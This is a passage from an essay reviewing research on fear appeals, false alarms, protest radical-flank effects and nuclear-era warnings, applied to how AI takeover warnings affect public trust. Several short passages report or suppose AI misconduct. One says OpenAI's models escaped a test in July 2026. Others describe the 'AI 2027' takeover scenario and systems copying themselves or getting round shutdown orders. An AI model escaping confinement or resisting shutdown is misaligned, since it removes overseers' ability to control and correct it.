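By the same reasoning, fear might work better on a minister than on a voter, because a minister can change the law. The minister might still feel powerless if other countries seemed certain to build the system anyway. The experiments provide little evidence on this, because 145 of the 248 samples in the largest review consisted of university students.

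Most people who see an anti-smoking advertisement already accept that smoking causes cancer, but many people who hear about an AI takeover doubt that it could happen, so the health results may overstate how well fear appeals would work for AI. The closest category to AI takeover in the review by Tannenbaum and colleagues was the environment and society, where fear appeals had an average effect of 0.24 across 13 samples, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.45. A small average benefit is a reasonable guess for sober warnings about AI, but the results for climate doubters suggest some audiences could react badly.

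These findings don't settle whether lurid warnings damage trust in the people who give them, because researchers seldom measure that trust. Tannenbaum and colleagues expected a warning to be more persuasive from a respected public body than from a company with something to sell, but most experiments included too little information about the source for them to check. In one study in their review, the effect was 0.25 when the source was credible and 0.06 when it wasn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. That comparison also tests only whether trust makes a warning more persuasive, not whether lurid warnings reduce trust, which is what critics of such stories worry about.

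The climate experiments don't show whether frightening messages damage the credibility of their source. Vlasceanu and colleagues asked about trust in climate research and the competence of climate scientists, but only in the comparison group, which had read Dickens, so we can't tell whether the gloomy message changed the answers. Powdthavee and colleagues did not measure trust. One of the few relevant results comes from a flu vaccine study in the review by Limbu and Huhmann, in which a mildly frightening message lowered people's opinion of the advertiser. This is a single study, and its message was far milder than a prediction of human extinction.

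Timing is also a problem. Of the samples whose timing Tannenbaum and colleagues recorded, 194 answered the questions on the day they saw the message and only 27 answered more than two weeks later. An experiment that ends the same afternoon can detect immediate disbelief or resentment, but not the loss of trust that might follow years later, when a predicted disaster has failed to arrive.

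## Do one speaker's exaggerations cost others their credibility?

Critics of lurid AI stories fear that careful people will lose credibility because of other people's exaggerations. This fear is partly well founded, because forecasters do lose some of their audience when their alarms prove false. But hardly anyone has measured whether other forecasters lose theirs too, and experiments have produced conflicting results on whether a movement's extremists help or hurt its moderates.

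### What false alarms do to a forecaster

Weather warnings provide the best evidence, since forecasters issue thousands of them and everyone can see whether the storm arrived. In the United States, about three in four tornado warnings are false alarms. Researchers use the term "false-alarm effect" for cases where people who have lived through many false alarms respond less to the next warning.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, looked for the effect in deaths and injuries from US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. They compared areas with different rates of false alarms, allowing for other differences such as how strong each tornado was and how many people lived nearby. Where the share of warnings that were false alarms was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12 to 29 per cent higher and expected injuries 14 to 32 per cent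 higher.

Simmons and Sutter could not assign false alarms at random, so areas with many of them may have differed from other areas in ways the analysis missed. They also counted casualties and inferred that people had ignored the warnings. Surveys support that inference, because people in counties with more false alarms are less likely to act on a warning. But they are no more likely to think that their county has many false alarms. Repeated alarms may weaken people's response without making them consciously think worse of the forecaster.

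LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested the cry wolf effect in a laboratory, where they could control the number of false alarms. For each of a series of nights, participants saw a forecast low and advice on whether to salt a town's roads, then made the decision themselves. They paid a large penalty if they left the roads unsalted and the temperature fell below freezing. PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015) reports that, among the 354 participants, those who had seen more false alarms were moderately less willing to follow the advice. People trusted and followed warnings more when the forecast included the probability of freezing.

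Giving a probability probably helps forecasters keep their credibility because a mild night doesn't contradict it. Someone who hears "a 30 per cent chance of ice" expects no ice most of the time, while someone who hears "salt the roads tonight" may feel misled if none forms. Forecasters can also give the probability and then say what to do about it. By the same logic, an AI researcher who says "one in ten" risks less credibility than one who says "everyone will die".

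Good forecasters can't avoid all false alarms. Suppose salting the roads costs a council £1,000 and an icy night without salt costs it £6,000. The council should salt whenever the chance of ice is above one in six. When the chance is one in five, it is right to salt, even though four times out of five there will be no ice and the money will be wasted.

Huw Price's principle, that bigger disasters justify warnings at lower odds, makes this problem much worse. If a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction is enough to justify a warning, 999 of every 1,000 warnings given at those odds will be false alarms, even if everyone judges the odds perfectly. People who follow the principle can limit the damage to their credibility by stating the low odds each time, which is another reason not to describe a possible disaster as certain.

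Fear of crying wolf can also do harm. Mackie (2016), in *'Deaf Ears'*, describes how officials who expect floods or bushfires may delay a warning or play down the danger because they worry that the public will tire of warnings. An AI company or a minister could make the same mistake about AI risks.

### When a warning prevents the disaster

People can also mistake a successful warning for a false alarm. In the 1990s, programmers warned that many computers stored years as two digits and would read "00" as 1900 instead of 2000. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. On 1 January 2000, planes kept flying and the power stayed on, and many people concluded that the experts had raised a false alarm.

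The Y2K bug caused little trouble, which could mean either that the repairs worked or that the danger had been exaggerated. Italy and Russia did much less to prepare than the United States and Britain and also had little trouble, which suggests that the most frightening predictions, of collapsing banks and power grids, were exaggerated. But countries that had prepared less were often less dependent on computers, and they benefited from repairs that software makers had already made elsewhere. Some faults did get through. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and wrongly told more than 150 of them that they had a low risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. The bug was real and much of the repair work was worthwhile, even though predictions of general collapse were probably wrong.

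The same confusion could follow a successful AI warning. If governments make companies prove they can shut down their systems and no system escapes, sceptics could say that none was ever going to. People who give warnings can partly protect their credibility by saying beforehand what they expect to happen if nobody acts. They could then compare that prediction with what happens to companies or countries that ignored the advice, if there are any. This comparison is impossible for extinction, because one careless developer would be enough to kill everyone.

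### Do other people who warn lose trust too?

*Apocalypse now?* (Rode and Fischbeck, 2021) collected 79 predictions, going back to 1970, that climate change would cause a catastrophe by a particular date. By the end of 2020, 48 of them had passed their dates without the predicted catastrophe. About 43 per cent of the 79 mentioned no uncertainty about the date.

Apocalyptic forecasts can only damage a forecaster's record because, as Rode and Fischbeck point out, people observe them only when they fail. Unlike someone who correctly predicts a string of recessions, someone who predicts the end of the world can't build a reputation by being right repeatedly.

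They also found that forecasts which mentioned uncertainty had a smaller presence online, and that scientists mentioned uncertainty far more often than others did. The public therefore tends to hear more from people who leave uncertainty out, which could explain why careful scientists share the blame for other people's failed predictions. If most of the climate forecasts that a newspaper reader remembers came from overconfident activists, she may judge "the climate people" by those activists' record.

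But Rode and Fischbeck inferred this loss of trust rather than measuring it. They studied the forecasts and their visibility, not what people thought of climate scientists after a predicted date had passed. They sensibly advise scientists to earn belief in large predictions by first getting smaller ones right, but this advice doesn't show how much the failed predictions reduced trust.

Carl Sagan's warnings of nuclear winter led to a well-known dispute, but researchers can't use one case to separate the effect of a mistake from the politics around it. To test whether one scientist's failed forecast damages another's credibility, they would have to show the forecast to one group, show another group nothing, and ask both to rate a different scientist who had made no such forecast. The weather studies don't test this either, because most people get their official warnings from a single source.

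Experiments on conspiracy theories come closer to measuring harm that spreads. In *The social consequences of conspiracism* (2014), the psychologists Daniel Jolley and Karen Douglas gave people articles about government plots, such as the claim that British officials were involved in the death of Princess Diana. Those who read an article supporting the theories were less inclined to vote or otherwise take part in politics than those who read one against them. In another experiment, an article presenting climate change as a hoax made readers less inclined to reduce their carbon footprint. Feelings of powerlessness partly explained both results.

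These experiments show that a conspiracy theory can make people less willing to act on something it doesn't directly discuss, as when an article about Diana's death made readers less willing to vote in a local election. The claim that an AI has already escaped and that governments are hiding it might well have a similar effect, since it also suggests that ordinary politics is a sham. This is a concern for campaigners who want people to write to their representatives.

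The comparison is limited because the climate article denied a danger, while an AI conspiracy story exaggerates one and might make some readers more eager to act. Jolley and Douglas also measured what people intended to do straight after reading. They did not test whether a reader who laughs at an AI conspiracy story then thinks less of a computer scientist with a serious argument.

### Whether extremists help or hurt moderates

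Sociologists have studied a related question about protest movements. They call a movement's more extreme groups its radical flank, and those groups' effect on support for the moderates a radical flank effect. Extremists who smash windows may increase that support by making moderates who hold placards look reasonable (a contrast effect). They may also reduce it, if the public decides that anyone who shares their cause is probably like them (guilt by association).

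Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested this in two experiments with 2,772 Americans in total. In the second, on climate change, all participants read about a group called Climate Action Today. Some read that it held peaceful marches, and others that it damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones at their employees' cars. The group's demands also varied, from phasing out fossil fuels for cars and buildings over 15 years to ending all fossil fuel use within one year. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group.

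Reading about violence made people like the violent group much less, but it slightly increased support for the moderate group. Support for the moderates averaged 73.2 points out of 100 after people read about violence and 69.3 after they read about marches. This is a standardised effect of about 0.14, which is smaller than the effect of a typical fear appeal. The experiment on animal rights found an effect of about the same size. Reading about violence didn't reduce support for the broader cause in either experiment.

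The demands made no significant difference to support for the moderates. People strongly disliked the group that wanted to end fossil fuels within a year, but this did not make them think worse or better of the moderate group. This is the most useful result for the dispute over MIRI, whose demand for a worldwide halt to advanced AI is extreme but whose methods are lawful. It suggests that such a demand may reduce support for MIRI without reducing support for groups that ask for less.

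Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design favoured a contrast effect, because participants read about the two groups one after the other, which invites comparison. Someone who hears about an extremist and a moderate months apart may remember only that both belong to the same movement. The researchers also warn that opponents could reverse the effect by persuading the public that the two groups are really one.

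In *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) studied a week-long campaign in November 2022, in which the British group Just Stop Oil blocked the M25, the motorway around London. Researchers surveyed 1,415 people just before and just after the campaign. In an earlier report on the surveys, the research group Social Change Lab found that people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental organisation.

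The link between awareness of Just Stop Oil and support for Friends of the Earth was weak. Awareness rose by 0.21 points on average, and each extra point went with 0.09 points more support. Even if the protests caused all of that link, it would account for only about 0.02 of the 0.06-point rise in support. The United Nations climate conference COP27 took place at the same time, and people who followed the news more closely may have heard more about both groups. Social Change Lab replies that awareness of Just Stop Oil was not linked to greater support for climate policies, as it probably would have been if the conference were responsible. That reply is reasonable, but it is weaker evidence than a comparison group would have provided.

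Averages may also hide differences between groups. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil tended to go with lower support for climate policies among people who felt little connection to Friends of the Earth, and with higher support among those who felt a strong connection. This pattern was clear when the researchers compared different people but uncertain when they looked at changes over the two weeks. Similarly, the gloomy climate message seemed to lower support for climate policies among people who doubted the problem.

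A much larger French experiment contradicts the idea that extremists help. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* tested reactions to a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport and damage to infrastructure. More extreme protests caused larger drops in support for the protesters, in willingness to join the climate movement and in support for policies such as a carbon tax. A moderate group did not benefit from comparison with more extreme protesters.

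| | Simpson and colleagues, climate experiment | Ostarek and colleagues | *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,656 Americans | 1,415 Britons | 8,001 French citizens |
| Extreme protests | Property damage and stone-throwing | Blocking a motorway | Occupying an office, blocking transport, damaging infrastructure |
| Comparison | The same group protesting peacefully | The same people before the campaign | A control condition |
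| Support for moderates | Slightly higher | Slightly higher as awareness of the extremists rose | No gain found |
| Support for climate policies | No loss found | No clear link to awareness | Lower |

If the French experiment divided people about evenly among its five conditions, each had about 1,600 people, enough to detect an effect as small as the one in the American experiments. It found no benefit to moderates, and at that size the result is real evidence against a general rule that extremists help them, though national politics and the choice of groups may explain some of the difference between the French and American results.

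Smaller studies are mixed too. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues found that extremists increased support for moderates in a British experiment about university catering. In an American experiment about fracking, extremists did not increase support for moderates and only lost support for themselves. Nylund and colleagues found in two studies of climate protest that disruption put people off the activists, but they found no evidence that it harmed the wider movement (as described in Anthropocene Magazine, 2025).

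All these studies found that extreme conduct tends to reduce support for the extremists. Any benefit to the moderates is small and unreliable, and the French result shows that extreme conduct can harm the whole cause. None of the studies tested exaggeration, which is the conduct at issue in most disputes about AI warnings. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* includes inflammatory rhetoric among the extreme tactics that attract publicity but reduce support. But calling an executive a murderer is different from giving an overconfident date for the end of the world, and people may forgive one more readily than the other.

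### The attack at Sam Altman's home

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's San Francisco home, setting an outside gate on fire. No one was injured. According to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), authorities allege that a 20-year-old man had travelled from Texas intending to kill Altman. Reuters' *Man charged after Molotov cocktail attack on OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home* (2026) reports that he was also charged with trying to set fire to OpenAI's headquarters, and that the FBI said he was carrying an "anti-AI" document he had written. According to court documents cited by Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026) of the Associated Press, he had written about "our impending extinction".

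Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder (Bloomberg, *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman*, 2026). At a July hearing, a judge set a date for a preliminary hearing, and new details emerged about the man's mental health (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). The allegations had not yet gone to trial. Two days after the firebombing, police arrested two other people after a gunshot at the same house (Global News, 2026), but that alone doesn't show that the gunshot was related to AI.

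No survey appears to have asked the same people about AI safety groups before and after the attack, so nobody knows whether it changed the groups' reputation. Based on the radical flank studies, groups that publish papers and lobby lawmakers may have looked more reasonable in comparison with the firebombing, or people may have decided that talk of extinction leads to violence. *Fortune*'s headline on the Associated Press report called the accused an "AI doomer", a label that journalists also apply to peaceful researchers. The shared label could lead readers to associate those researchers with the attack, but the headline doesn't show that any readers did.

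The attack also doesn't show that exaggeration causes violence. The accused's reported writings suggest he believed in the danger, but they don't show whether he learned of it from a careful argument, a lurid video or both. An accurate warning can drive someone to violence too, and millions of people have heard exaggerated warnings without attacking anybody.

Most protest against AI companies has been much milder. In August 2026, 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for about two hours before officers removed them, according to *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026). The French experiment suggests that occupying an office loses some support, though less than destroying things does. Activists may also be harmed in ways that opinion surveys don't measure. In September, Krištopaitytė (2026) reported on one company's plans to monitor its opponents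 in *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists*. It isn't clear whether the attack prompted those plans, but a violent act can give a company a reason to monitor people who had no part in it.

### AI's own record of warnings

AI has had false alarms of its own. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a text in fairly convincing prose. The company held back the full version because it feared people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. It admitted it was not sure this was the right decision, but headlines soon called the model "too dangerous to release". OpenAI published larger versions in stages and the full model that November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

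The warning about GPT-2 itself was a false alarm, though a hedged one. Delaying the full release might have prevented harm, as the computer repairs did before 2000, but the feared flood of fake writing did not arrive even after anyone could download the full model. The broader worry was much better founded, since later models made fluent fake text cheap and easy to produce.

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, saying it was much better at hacking than earlier models. It gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software first. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. It was less clear whether the model was much better in practice at finding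 flaws. The evidence therefore supported Anthropic's warning in part. The warning could easily have sounded like a repeat of the GPT-2 story from 2019, but people who had decided after GPT-2 that such warnings were only marketing would have been wrong to ignore this one.

It is also hard to judge fully whether that month's caution was justified. In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the general public with extra safeguards. If attackers do little damage with such models, the safeguards may have worked, organisations may have fixed their software early enough, or the danger may have been smaller than it looked.

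Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published the scenario "AI 2027" with four co-authors in April 2025. It describes month by month how AI systems take over AI research in 2027 and soon become superintelligent. In one of its two endings, they kill almost everyone. In November 2025 Kokotajlo said that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario and that his estimate was now around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. He added that the authors' estimates were already later than 2027 when they published it.

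Changing a forecast when the evidence changes is good practice, and it would be unfair to treat the revision as proof of dishonesty. But the authors chose a title with an earlier date than the one they thought best represented their views. Many people will have seen the title but not the explanation. If 2027 ends without superintelligence, those people will probably count the forecast as a failure, and the authors will be partly responsible.

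| Warning | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's early claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010 | Failed |
| OpenAI's fear that people would misuse GPT-2 | Failed for that model, but the general concern about fake text held |
| The warning that AI systems could break out of their confines without anyone intending it | Held in a limited form when OpenAI's models escaped a test in July 2026 |
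| Anthropic's warning about the hacking ability of Mythos | Partly held |
| The superintelligence described in "AI 2027" | Cannot be scored yet; the authors' own estimates are later |
| Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Cannot be scored yet, and survival would not refute "could" |

The warnings that proved correct were about what AI systems can do, which is easier to check than forecasts of extinction. They also had consequences inside the industry. Euronews' *The people building AI now want governments to slow down* (2026) reports that soon after the July escape, employees of AI companies asked governments to help slow development. But the accuracy of these smaller predictions should raise confidence in forecasts of extinction only modestly.

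These six examples are too few, and too well known, to give AI forecasters a fair overall score. People remember spectacular failures and successes, and forget the many predictions that were roughly right. A proper record would include every dated warning from a chosen group of speakers, along with confident reassurances that AI would not be able to do something by a given date. It would also grade a 10 per cent forecast differently from a prediction stated as certain. A forecaster who gives ten separate events a 10 per cent chance each should expect about one of them to happen. If five did, the forecaster's probabilities would have been too low.

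Researchers could fill the largest gap in the evidence by surveying a panel of people before and after the end of 2027. They could first ask how much the panel trusts the "AI 2027" team, other researchers who warn of a takeover but have given no date, and scientists in an unrelated field. If superintelligence has not arrived by January 2028, they could ask the same people again. A fall in trust limited to the "AI 2027" team would suggest that audiences judge each group separately. If trust in the other AI researchers also fell, while trust in the unrelated scientists stayed the same, critics would have direct evidence that one group's failed date had damaged others' credibility.

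## What nuclear warnings and films did

People have been warning the public about nuclear weapons since 1945, so historians can trace the effects of those warnings over decades. Both sides of the AI dispute cite them, but only some of their favourite examples are well documented.

### The scientists who set out to frighten America

In January 1946 the chemist Harold Urey, a Nobel prize winner, began an article in *Collier's* magazine with the words "I write this to frighten you." Urey belonged to a movement of scientists, many of whom had helped build the atomic bomb. They wanted an international body to control atomic energy before other countries made their own bombs. According to Smith's *A peril and a hope* (1965), their main points were that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself, that no defence against it would work, and that an arms race would probably destroy civilisation.

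In *Fallout*, the historian Paul Boyer (1998) shows that atomic scientists used fear deliberately. They expected mass fear to produce a mass demand for international control, which they called for at the end of nearly every speech. The office manager of the Atomic Scientists of Chicago advised a speaker to "Scare them a little, and incidentally give them some scientific background." A Chicago radio programme described the city after an imagined attack, sealed off by troops with its dead unburied. *Reader's Digest* published a scenario in which a radioactive mist left 389,101 New Yorkers dead or missing.

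That death toll was sensational, since nobody could have known the exact number. An editor at the magazine told J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, that he wanted a similar article to be as sensational as the facts allowed, including facts "which could be true". The scientists' main points were much sounder. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, ending the American monopoly after four years.

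Some people objected at the time to using fear to warn the public. The physicist Niels Bohr wanted the scientists to talk more about cooperation. David Lilienthal, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, complained in 1947 that Americans had heard almost nothing but horror stories for two years, and he called fear "an unreliable ally".

In January 1950 President Truman approved work on the hydrogen bomb, and the public overwhelmingly supported him. A year later Eugene Rabinowitch, who had helped lead the fear campaign, concluded that it had been worse than a failure. Americans had learned that the bomb was terrible but not that negotiation was the best way to escape it, so they looked for safety in having more and bigger bombs than anyone else.

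Boyer agrees with Rabinowitch and goes further, tracing the arms race and the anti-Soviet hysteria of those years to the terror that the scientists had cultivated. His evidence can't support so strong a claim. The Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control, then tested a bomb, and in 1950 its ally North Korea invaded the South. After these events, Americans might well have wanted a hydrogen bomb even if no scientist had tried to frighten them. Boyer himself mentions Soviet policy and anti-communism among the causes of the movement's decline. Smithsonian Magazine's *Atomic Energy Campaign* (2023) puts more weight on the scientists' disagreements and poor organisation.

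They also had one success. Physics World's *Atomic secrets and the red scare* credits their public campaigning with helping to put atomic energy under a civilian agency instead of the army, though Boyer thinks the law that did this created only the appearance of civilian control.

Even read cautiously, this history should worry people who warn about AI. The atomic scientists' audience believed them, and their central predictions came true, but the scientists lost the argument over what to do because the same fear supported a different remedy. Someone who accepts that superintelligence would be immensely dangerous may likewise conclude that their own country should build it first.

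People can also end up fearing something other than the danger they were warned about. The historian Spencer Weart, quoted in *Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace*, writes that in the first years after Hiroshima people "did not fear anything specific or immediate" but felt that the ground had fallen away beneath them. In *Nuclear fear revisited*, Crease describes Weart's discovery that stories of nuclear disaster repeat much older plots, in which arrogant scientists release powers they can't control. *The Rise of Nuclear Fear*, Scientific American's review of a later book by Weart, lists some of what Cold War fear helped to produce, including the environmental movement, a deeper dread of cancer and a phobia about nuclear power. The scientists of 1946 had not asked for any of these. According to Publishers Weekly's *Nuclear Fear*, Weart implicitly blames antinuclear activists as much as the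 nuclear industry for manipulating facts.

Fear of fallout helped produce the test ban treaty of 1963. From 1954, Americans gradually learned that bomb tests were spreading strontium-90, a radioactive substance that can cause cancer, and that it was turning up in mothers' milk and babies' teeth. Officials played down the danger. Boyer thinks public alarm was crucial to the pressure that led to the treaty, although the Cuban missile crisis had also given the American and Soviet governments a strong reason to agree.

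Fallout was easier to campaign about than atomic war because laboratories could measure it and governments could stop most of it by ending above-ground tests. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned those tests but left the arms race largely intact, and public engagement with the issue of nuclear weapons declined afterwards.

### *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about people in Kansas and Missouri before and after a nuclear war. *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) puts the audience at about 100 million. The film reached 46 per cent of all homes with a television and 62 per cent of those where a set was on.

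The film was horrifying, but it did not exaggerate what was known about nuclear war. Its writer drew on government reports and material from disarmament campaigners, and a closing caption said that a real attack would probably be worse. Reagan administration officials had given a much less accurate picture. One had said that with enough shovels to dig shelters, "everyone is going to make it." The film is therefore much better evidence about the effects of vividness than about the effects of exaggeration.

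Both sides of the nuclear debate expected ABC's *The Day After* to have an enormous effect. Campaigners for a freeze on testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons held viewing parties to recruit members, and one boasted that ABC was doing a $7 million advertising job for them. Conservatives predicted "ignorant public hysteria". Doctors kept the following day free, but the hotlines set up for distressed viewers received few calls.

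Researchers had prepared for the broadcast too. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed the same households two weeks before the film and again afterwards. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, ran random national telephone surveys before and after the film on the evening of the broadcast. The psychologist Susan Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed these projects and many others, including a study by the political scientists Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman. Most of the main results below come from her review.

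| Outcome | What researchers found |
|---|---|
| Thinking about nuclear war | Rose among viewers and non-viewers, then faded after several weeks |
| Expectations of life after a nuclear war | Became bleaker about shelter, food, medical care and survival |
| Views on arms control and defence spending | No measurable change |
| Belief that one's own political action could help | No effect according to Fiske; a fall according to Schofield and Pavelchak |
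| Intention to act against nuclear war | Rose, especially among viewers |
| Support for Reagan | Rose, according to Crossen and colleagues |

The result for policy views is the firmest. More than a dozen papers, using national, local and classroom samples, failed to find that the film changed them. One reason is that 77 per cent of Americans already supported a freeze if the Soviet Union joined it, which left few people to convert. Another is that the film recommended no policy.

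*The Day After* had a more impressive effect on viewers' understanding. Feldman and Sigelman, among others, found that people became more pessimistic about whether they would survive and whether the country could rebuild. This was probably a move towards the truth, since officials had been telling people they could survive a nuclear war by digging shelters. Feldman and Sigelman also found that less educated viewers were especially likely to think and worry more about nuclear war.

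Researchers found it harder to separate the film's effect from that of the publicity around it. Schofield and Pavelchak saw many of the same changes in people who had not watched, presumably because of the publicity. Comparing viewers with non-viewers would miss any effect that the publicity had on both groups. Comparing answers from before and after the broadcast includes the effect of everything else that happened in those weeks. Three days after the broadcast, for example, the Soviet Union walked out of arms talks as new American missiles arrived in West Germany.

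People in Schofield and Pavelchak's survey felt less able to prevent a nuclear war but said they were more likely to try. This seems to conflict with the theory that frightened people act only if they believe they can make a difference. But the action people took was modest. Some called an antinuclear telephone number or contacted campaign groups, mostly for information, and Crossen and colleagues found no new antinuclear crusade.

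The White House's preparation for the film may help explain Reagan's gain. *The Apocalypse will be Televised* (Underwood, 2011) uses records in the Reagan Library to show that the White House planned to defend nuclear deterrence and put senior officials on television. Immediately after the broadcast, Secretary of State George Shultz told ABC's viewers that the film showed why nuclear war was unacceptable and that preventing one had long been American policy. Viewers frightened by the film could accept this and trust the president more. The study can't show how much of the gain Shultz produced. Campaigners had paid little attention to the possibility that their opponents would use the film too.

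Four years later ABC aired *Amerika*, a miniseries with the opposite politics, about a Soviet occupation of the United States by troops under a United Nations flag. According to George Weigel's column for the Ethics and Public Policy Center (EPPC, 1987), 49 per cent of people surveyed beforehand thought the UN was doing a good job, as did 50 per cent of those who watched when surveyed afterwards. The share who thought military spending was too high fell from 45 to 42 per cent.

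These findings don't support the fear that a lurid film will discredit its cause. Support for a freeze did not fall, and Fiske mentions no sign that viewers took the subject less seriously. However, the surveys measured trust in government, and Fiske reports nothing about trust in the scientists and doctors who were giving the same warning.

Some campaigners came to doubt their own methods. Members of Physicians for Social Responsibility gave a speech, which they called the "bombing run", describing what a nuclear weapon would do to the audience's own town. *Scared stiff* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1986) reports that the group's director decided the speech's time had passed when a listener interrupted to say, "We know all that, but what can we do?"

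### What the film did to Reagan

Reagan watched *The Day After* nearly six weeks before the public did. In his *Diary Entry* for 10 October, Reagan (1983) called it very effective and said it "left me greatly depressed". People who credit the film with changing history usually quote those words. Reagan already believed in deterrence, and his less often quoted conclusion was that the United States had to do all it could "to have a deterrent" and to see that there was never a nuclear war.

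On 18 November Reagan dismissed the film as "anti-nuke" propaganda and wrote that his administration would "take it over" and say that it justified existing policy. In the same diary entry he described a briefing on America's plans for nuclear war as "a most sobering experience". He also wrote that the Soviets were so afraid of being attacked that somebody ought to tell them no one intended to attack them.

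Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, argues that the events of that autumn, including the film, led to a "stark reversal" in Reagan's rhetoric and policy. Reagan did give a notably conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union in January 1984, and in 1987 he signed a treaty abolishing a whole class of nuclear missiles. But the film was only one of several possible causes. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner in September, and in November they had reportedly mistaken a NATO exercise for preparations for a real attack. The briefing on the actual war plan may also have influenced him.

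Overpeck finds no immediate effect on Reagan's foreign policy. The missiles went to Europe on schedule, and more than a year passed before the two countries resumed arms talks. According to some accounts, Reagan sent the film's director, Nicholas Meyer, a telegram thanking him for his part in the later treaty. Meyer has said the telegram is a myth.

The film upset a president who already hated the idea of nuclear war. It may have been one of several experiences that made him more willing to negotiate, but the evidence doesn't support a larger role than that.

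### *WarGames* and a question that officials could answer

There is a stronger case that another film, *WarGames*, influenced policy. In the film, released in June 1983, a teenager uses his home computer to break into the system that controls America's nuclear missiles, thinking he has found a game. The military's computer starts to play out a nuclear war and nearly launches the missiles.

In *Dark Territory* (2016), the journalist Fred Kaplan describes what happened next. Reagan saw the film at Camp David on its opening weekend. A few days later, at a White House meeting about other matters, he described the plot and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether anyone could break into the country's most sensitive computers. A week later, Vessey reported that the problem was much worse than the president thought. In September 1984, after 15 months of work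 by officials, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, a policy for protecting government computers and communications.

The directive had a flaw unrelated to the film. It gave the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications, a leading role in protecting civilian systems as well. Members of Congress objected, and in 1987 Congress passed a law that gave much of the civilian work to another agency.

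Reagan's question was useful partly because experts already knew the answer. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had warned in a 1967 paper that outsiders could break into networked computers. When the screenwriters of *WarGames* consulted him, he said their plot was plausible because officers sometimes left connections open so that they could work from home. Ware's paper was 16 years old by the time the film prompted a president to ask about the problem. Reagan might have asked soon anyway, because that summer the press reported that teenagers in Milwaukee had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory.

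*WarGames* also shows a loss of control. The military puts a computer in charge of the missiles because human officers hesitated to fire during a drill, and the computer can't tell the difference between winning a game and starting a war. But the 1984 directive dealt only with intruders. Officials could investigate a break-in within a week, but in 1983 they would have struggled to find anyone who could test how an autonomous machine might pursue the wrong goal. Today a minister who has watched a film about AI could ask whether a particular company's system can copy itself to another computer or get round an order to shut down, and researchers can test for both.

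### Nuclear winter

Three weeks before *The Day After*, the astronomer Carl Sagan described a further danger of nuclear war in the Sunday newspaper magazine *Parade*. Burning cities would send up huge amounts of soot. If the soot rose above the level where rain could wash it out, it would block sunlight for months. Temperatures would drop and crops would fail.

The scientific paper behind the article, which Sagan wrote with Richard Turco and three other scientists, appeared in *Science* almost eight weeks later. They calculated that after many kinds of large nuclear war, temperatures on land could fall to between −15 and −25 °C. Their simple model represented the atmosphere as a single column of air and left out winds and the heat stored in the oceans. They acknowledged that this heat would make the cooling milder near coasts.

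About 100 scientists examined the findings of Sagan's team at a closed meeting in April 1983, and *Science* had its own reviewers, so Powell is too harsh in claiming, in a University of Chicago thesis, that the team avoided the normal channels of scientific review and put hype first. But *Parade*'s readers saw the conclusion before most experts could read the calculation, so the first public argument was largely about Sagan.

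Later estimates were milder. In 1986 two climate scientists, Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, published results from a three-dimensional model that included winds and some of the oceans' warmth. They found that summer temperatures on land in the northern mid-latitudes would drop by about 10 to 15 °C, well under half of the original figure, and they compared the result to autumn instead of winter. A summer 10 °C too cold can still destroy a harvest, and they thought the harm to farming could be severe even though they considered a global apocalypse extremely unlikely.

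Sagan made his worst public mistake in 1991, as the Gulf War began, when he warned that if Iraq set fire to Kuwait's oil wells, the smoke might rise high enough to disrupt harvests across much of South Asia. Iraqi forces lit more than 600 wells. The sky over the Gulf went dark at noon and temperatures there fell by several degrees, but most of the smoke stayed low and washed out of the air within days or weeks, and Asia's harvests were not disrupted. The physicist Fred Singer, who had debated Sagan on television, was much closer to the truth when he predicted that rain would soon remove the smoke. Sagan later listed the forecast among his own errors in *The Demon-Haunted World*.

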